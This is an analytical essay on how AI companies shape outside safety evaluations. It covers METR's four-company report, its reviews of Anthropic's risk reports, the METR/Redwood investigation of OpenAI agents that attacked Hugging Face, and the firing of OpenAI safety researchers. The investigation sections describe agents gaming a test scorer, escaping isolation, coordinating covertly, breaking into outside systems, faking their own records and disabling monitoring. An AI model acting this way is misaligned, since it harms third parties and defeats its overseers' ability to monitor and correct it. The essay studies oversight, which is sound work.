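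METR does not say in its footnote that any company left, but the published report could look the same if one had. xAI, for example, has given METR access for other work but is not among the four companies. Readers cannot tell from its absence alone whether it declined to take part, was never asked, or joined and then left.

METR describes writing the private reports before the companies approved any information, so a company could apparently have read METR's verdict on it and then withdrawn. This timing makes the exit option more serious, because the companies with the worst results would have had the most to gain by leaving.

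METR concluded that agents at the companies studied plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. If a company with worse results had withdrawn, the first finding would still be true, and the full picture would be even more worrying. The second finding would still hold for the companies that stayed, but one bad result at a company that withdrew could make it false for the industry.

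Companies may also leave for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff or a legal worry. An invented example shows why they might want to do so quietly. Suppose METR begins 100 assessments and finds a serious problem in 20 of them. Half of the companies with a serious problem leave, as do a tenth of the rest:

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Share with a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
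| All that began | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Left | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Stayed | 10 | 72 | 12% |

If METR didn't disclose which companies had left, readers would think 12 per cent of companies had serious problems, when the true figure was 20 per cent. But if METR named every company that left, readers would reasonably suspect all 18, even though eight of them had no serious problems. A company with nothing to hide might refuse to join on those terms.

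METR offered the exit because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and without it there might have been no report covering all four. METR could have disclosed only how many companies began and how many finished, without naming them, but there are so few large AI developers that people would soon have guessed the identity of any company that left.

The exit could also have made METR more reluctant to contest redactions. Suppose that one disputed passage is worth 1 to METR's readers, and everything else METR has learned from that company is worth 20. If METR insists on keeping the passage, there is a probability p that the company leaves and takes everything with it. Otherwise METR gets its way. On average, insisting is worthwhile only if

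(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20, so p < 1/21.

METR should therefore give way if it thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance that the company will leave. The numbers are invented, but they show how a right that no company used could still have affected what METR published.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. METR criticised Anthropic's arguments in these reviews, whereas it built its own case in the Frontier Risk Report. Readers learned more from these reviews about what Anthropic had cut, but in 2026 Anthropic also had the power to stop METR from publishing.

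| METR's publication | Non-public evidence it saw | Company's power over METR's text | Known changes to METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Anthropic's report with and without redactions, checklist answers, one staff interview | Review under a confidentiality agreement | None |
| Review, March 2026 | Five redacted passages, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions, or a veto on the whole review | One minor point reworded |
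| Review, May 2026 | A supplement on Anthropic's staff survey and internal monitoring | Redactions, or a veto on the whole review | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and information from four companies | Removal of the company's own non-public information, or silent exit | An unstated number of details removed |

Anthropic voluntarily published the first of these documents, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. It covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their users' or developers' intentions in ways that led to a catastrophe.

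Anthropic gave METR the draft in August 2025, with its proposed redactions marked, and asked it to comment on them in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the redactions by how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one in the public version.

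METR thought one set of cuts did matter. Anthropic had removed an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR had relied on this estimate in judging what the model could do, and asked Anthropic to tell readers more about it. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate but did not give the number. METR had not been able to verify the number, but agreed that it should stay secret.

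METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for instance by rewarding reasoning that looked acceptable. Such pressure could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. Readers can see the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

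This was an honest mistake as far as anyone knows, and METR's questions helped Anthropic find it. It also shows that a company's assurance is weak evidence unless someone checks it. METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

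The October review covers the final version of Anthropic's report, which Anthropic completed after responding to METR's criticism. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed real weaknesses, which is a good reason to let it see a draft. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* adds that its main authors largely agreed with the reviews but thought more time could have settled some disagreements.

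In March 2026, METR changed its practice for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 by publishing two reviews, one of the text it first received and one of Anthropic's revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review. Readers can now see METR's original objections and which ones it dropped after Anthropic made changes.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses all five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found most of these labels accurate, but one passage contained no intellectual property and was instead commercially sensitive, and the public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information shared only in private messages.

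Anthropic could have vetoed this review. It used its editorial control once, on a minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed between two models. It also let METR disclose that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which METR had learned about privately.

On paper, a veto is a much stronger power than the companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the document, so outsiders could have noticed a veto, whereas a company could leave the Frontier Risk Report unnoticed. METR says that in future it wants to end the general veto and let companies make only redactions.

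The third review gave Anthropic the most reason to use its veto. It covered the section of the company's February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members and wrote that none of them believed the model had reached the threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

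METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, so METR objected to the word "none". METR did not find that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that staff might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers were worrying.

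The survey had other weaknesses. Its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff also read in the questionnaire that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the 16 staff, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Anthropic asked for no redactions in either version. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its editorial control to suppress criticism, at least in the reviews the public knows about. METR's *Updates* page also lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so the criticism did not end the relationship.

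METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed in the third if it had had to rely on the original report alone. Its own tests persuaded it, as did the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated research in an important field. An evaluator working before the model's release would not have had that second piece of evidence.

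## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two months after METR published its study of four companies, OpenAI asked it to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. OpenAI gave them more evidence when they asked for it. The company also chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published.

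In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents separate and off the internet, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks, and most of the attackers were apparently trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories.

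### Seven questions about the agents

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models, this time worth about $400,000.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself, a benchmark called ExploitGym, contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair one, because ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

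None of the questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's internal investigation. It left out three questions that METR had earlier recommended for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

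OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that 26 June was when agents first gained administrator access to the internal software server where they also left their messages, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start date. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. That period left out the message boards that agents had been using since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

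The investigation's narrow scope kept outsiders away from the questions whose answers could have hurt OpenAI most. It also made the job possible, since three people with two days on site could not have investigated everything. The investigators told readers plainly what they had not examined, and the web version of their report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the dates in scope at the top.

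### How two days became six

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, they received about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which they later pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The full set arrived late on the final day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their data was.

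OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Before the visit, they proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

On the second visit the investigators measured how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the author in only three of the 15 cases. If their transcripts had contained half of the authors, the chance of finding three or fewer would have been

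(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 1.8 per cent,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of finding none, one, two or three authors out of 15.

OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the 15. If half the authors were present, a result that low would occur about 30 per cent of the time, so the small sample was no longer conclusive. In a larger check, OpenAI took around 300 messages about the attack and traced only a quarter of them to the transcripts it had supplied. It estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, confirming that the outsiders had been working with a minority of the evidence.

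For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. It had chosen the earlier ones by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents doing other things. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, and METR estimates that the agents in them produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

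The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had faked parts of their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such fakes. All the fakes they found were small tests, but a report based on the first visit would have missed them.

METR does not accuse OpenAI of holding back evidence. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and its staff were collecting data for outsiders during an emergency. OpenAI could have accepted the investigators' offer to publish sooner with the gaps described, but it chose to give them a fuller set of data. However, the original plan allowed two days, and each further visit required an invitation from OpenAI.

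### Reading OpenAI's evidence with OpenAI's model

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR describes as forthcoming. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

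Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold to speed up the work. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

METR warns that this model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had given malicious code a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators spot-checked the model's work where they could. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They judged, probably rightly, that nobody could have covered so much material in the time without AI help, but using this model meant they relied on OpenAI for both the evidence and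 the tool they used to read it.

### What OpenAI could remove or influence

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. In METR's four-company study, the companies had a similar power over their own information, but METR could also draw on public documents and its own tests. In this investigation, almost every finding came from OpenAI's transcripts, so OpenAI could have redacted nearly the whole report.

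OpenAI's most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. A rival might learn something from such passages about how OpenAI trains its models, though OpenAI did not explain why it allowed that number.

The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of the agents' reasoning, which was often cryptic. In one passage, an agent considered whether faked records would fool the scorer. That passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

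OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main research model, and the investigators marked the cut in the text. This is probably the most important cut, because readers would want to know why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI described some of the model's training in its own report, but readers cannot tell whether that description includes the details removed from the investigators' report.

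The investigators state on the first page that, except where the text notes a cut, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". When OpenAI wanted something removed, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the cut. If they had failed to agree about an important passage, the investigators could have said so in the first-page statement. This gave the investigators some leverage, since such a warning might have embarrassed OpenAI more than the missing passage would have.

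A company can influence a report in ways that a redaction statement does not cover. OpenAI commented on four versions of the report, and in response the investigators made corrections and edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." As a hypothetical example, a draft could have said that OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed completely, and the final text could have said instead that the agents found ways around it. Both sentences would be true and nothing would have been left out, so the redaction statement would still be accurate, but readers would get a milder impression. METR does not describe the edits it made, and some of them may just have made a complicated report easier to follow.

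### The footnote about future invitations

In a footnote, the investigators write that two concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. As in the four-company study, METR needed to stay on good terms with AI companies. The investigators also had a new concern, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future.

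Both pressures favor a softer report, but they are not equally troubling. An evaluator that softens a report to protect its own access is serving itself, while one that worries about deterring other companies may be serving the public. No law obliged OpenAI to let METR investigate, and a company that expects a harsh report may decide to investigate alone. Outsiders might then learn nothing about the next incident.

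But this argument would justify leniency every time, because there will always be another incident that investigators want to be invited to examine. It also rewards a company for making its cooperation voluntary. If the law required companies to admit investigators, a company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next investigation.

The footnote is also less specific than METR's account of its four-company study, where METR explained that it had set a high bar for contesting redactions and had left out some unflattering claims. Readers do not learn from the footnote which judgement calls changed. The change might have been as small as a gentler adjective or as serious as an important cut that nobody contested. The investigators' assurance covers only the claims they made on the questions in scope, so readers cannot tell whether they would have made further claims if they had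 not needed the company's goodwill.

Their report contains plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI, but most of it concerns the agents' conduct. The most damaging facts about the conduct of OpenAI's staff came from OpenAI itself.

### Two reports on the same day

Both reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI had read several drafts of the outsiders' report and drew on their investigation in its own. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

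| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all from 7 July | April to late July |
| Main motive for the attack | Learning how the scorer worked | Finding solutions to the test |
| Faked records | In about 7 per cent of transcripts | No observed effect on the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Agents' reasoning and messages | Many quoted or paraphrased | Very few |
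| Missed warnings | Out of scope | Described |
| Effects of training | Out of scope | Described in part |

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, where they found agents using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, added restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

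OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. It admitted that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. It also disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating, and that some forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not set on hiding its mistakes, but nobody outside could check whether its account was complete, because the investigators' agreement excluded the subject.

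The reports disagree about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that, within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers but still had to make those answers look honestly earned. METR used an AI classifier to label 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, so the proportions are rough.

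The difference between the two reports on faked records matters more, because OpenAI plans to rely heavily on monitoring what agents think and do. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found fake outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use some other record, but neither report explains whether they do. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to question its statement about the logs.

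*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), a news report for Fortune, criticises OpenAI mainly for leaving out detail. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents and did not answer Fortune's question about it. It included no code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems in July. It also left out the more alarming messages between agents that its staff had already shown at Black Hat, a security conference. The outside report partly fills these gaps by summarising the agents' instructions and quoting many of their messages.

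OpenAI also called the attack an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It reported preliminary experiments in which the safeguards on its public products made such behaviour far less likely. These claims may well be true, but they are also the most reassuring way to present the incident, and the outside investigators could not test them because safeguards and the wider pattern of behaviour were out of scope.

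METR and Redwood thanked OpenAI for more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and for its staff's time, and wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The access was better than outsiders had come to expect. METR had only about 80 transcripts on its first day but nearly all the relevant ones by its last. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to share what it had learned with the wider field. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later named METR among four groups that would evaluate its models from inside. A critical report therefore did not end the relationship, although OpenAI also dismissed the employee who had been its contact for METR.

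### How long the victims waited

OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face sooner because it found out late. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts the ten days from the start of the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

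An alert about unusual activity on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and established that the agents were connected to the attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By this account, OpenAI informed Hugging Face about a day after the alert. Monitoring failed for most of the ten days, and the warnings in June and early July make that failure more serious, but they do not show that OpenAI concealed the attack once it knew.

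The Australian case is harder to excuse. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI therefore took between 10 and 40 days to report the breach after discovering it.

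The message went to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI could have telephoned. It could also have sent an early warning and followed it with details, though it did need to confirm what happened before telling a government that its software had broken in.

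The government also lost time. Staff checked the mailbox only once a day, and the department took five days to inform the national cyber security centre. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but, according to the government, no personal information.

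On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, with six examples that did not include the Australian breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls a "Slow Track", where it aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Caution makes sense because publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it exposes the victim to more attacks. But the rule also means that the public can learn last about cases with outside victims, which are usually the most embarrassing.

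OpenAI found the Australian breach in the same month that METR and Redwood completed their work. The timing also shows how much the scope of the July agreement mattered, because one of the questions METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine was whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses the company of breaking the state's law on unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on his claims.

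CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI in its complaint of obstructing its inquiries. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

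If OpenAI supplied the figure of 80, it did not hide the number of incidents from the state. The dispute is then about what happened in each incident, which could be anything from a trivial lapse to a serious break-in. A company facing a lawsuit also has ordinary legal reasons to answer narrowly. Bonta alleges more broadly that nobody can know the full extent of the violations or the future risk because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

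OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Other AI companies have also disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Pusateri said OpenAI had cooperated with the attorney general and cited its technical report and the independent report as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort".

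The independent report is weak support for that defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), Bonta's main charge is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, so they neither cleared OpenAI of this charge nor found it at fault.

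Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A state has every right to act on what a company admits, but other developers will notice that OpenAI's openness gave a prosecutor material to use. This makes it easier to understand the investigators' fear of discouraging future invitations.

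## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators can only ask for evidence they know exists. An employee who works with a company's logs every day can tell them which system recorded an event, which colleague first noticed a problem and whether a search was too narrow. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, Tomek Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI. Five weeks after their report appeared, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

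Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since the victims announced the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach. But the victims could not have described how the agents reasoned or what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand. Outsiders need the company's cooperation or an employee who will talk to learn these details.

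### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models by reading the chain of thought. Wang was a co-author. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

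*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of the months before the dismissals. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

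Greenblatt was also one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that the investigators would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep them from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff therefore had two reasons to talk to Greenblatt, and a conversation the company had approved for one purpose could easily have turned to the other.

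On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked the three researchers, who were among them, to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

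The three researchers wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, let its researchers talk openly with outside experts and keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

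In a memo on 7 October, a research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The three published the letter the next day. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere, and suggests treating the rules on outside contact as an early test.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

All three researchers described their dismissals on X. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes Balesni's and Wang's. The table combines these posts with what the researchers and OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal.

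| | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job; he believes his warnings about monitoring cost him that job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
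| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had needed access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. In a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express prints in full, OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR, KJZZ's source, that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

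### What remains in dispute

Neither side denies that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that researchers used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information and whether the researchers' safety advocacy played any part in their dismissal. The three say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also say they coordinated with board members and senior executives when talking to outsiders.

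The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, or who told The Information about Astra. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source. This is harder to settle because the researchers can no longer use the deleted messages to prove they were harmless, and OpenAI may be unable to prove they contained secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but OpenAI could still reasonably object to staff discussing sensitive work where it could not later check what they said.

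Some evidence counts against the view that the dismissals were simply retaliation. OpenAI had tolerated much public criticism from these employees. Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later named METR as one of its embedded evaluators, although the three had feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back. Wang also reports being given a reason for dismissal that had nothing to do with evaluators.

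Other evidence makes OpenAI's account hard to accept as it stands. The company dismissed three prominent advocates of monitoring and outside scrutiny at once, weeks after a damaging outside report, and gave at least one of them no specific explanation. It said it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox, but did not say what it did object to. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to describe any further breach, but it is asking the public to accept an allegation of misconduct that nobody outside the company can check.

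OpenAI's treatment of the other employees its security team questioned would help show whether the dismissals were retaliation. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if some of those employees had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI dismissed people for the same conduct whatever their views on safety.

### How a justified dismissal can silence others

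Employees who watch a colleague lose a job have to guess the reason, and their guess affects what they do next even if it is wrong. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI dismissed the three for being candid with METR. If it did, she puts the chance that a similar conversation would cost her own job at 10 per cent. If it did not, she sees no risk. Losing the job would cost her $2 million in pay and shares. The expected cost of one candid conversation is then

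0.20 × 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $40,000.

These numbers are invented, but even a small risk can keep the employee quiet, because she gains little personally from the conversation. If OpenAI could show that the three had done something she would never do, her risk might fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and the expected cost to $2,000. A vague explanation deters more people than a specific one, because staff who don't know exactly what is forbidden will also avoid things that are allowed. A company can therefore silence people unintentionally, even when the dismissal was entirely fair.

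Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are well placed to hear from former colleagues, but they are also parties to the dispute. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. As thezvi notes, current staff have not commented on the dismissals. Their silence may reflect fear, or ordinary caution while their employer is in a public dispute.

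Better evidence would come from comparing employees' behaviour before and after 1 October. OpenAI could count how many concerns staff raised through its internal channels and how many staff agreed to private interviews with evaluators. Evaluators could record how often staff volunteered information without being asked, and an outside body could survey staff anonymously. The comparison would also need to include other AI companies, because the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 gave staff across the industry more to report. A fall in informal contact would not be enough to show that staff were afraid, since they might have switched to a new official channel introduced by OpenAI.

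The dismissals also drew attention in Congress. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### The exit agreements and dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had faced similar accusations two years earlier. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

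Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes the leak was a pretext for firing him, and that the real reason was a memo raising security concerns with the board. He also says OpenAI formally warned him about the memo. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that the kind of discussions with outsiders OpenAI held against him were normal at the company.

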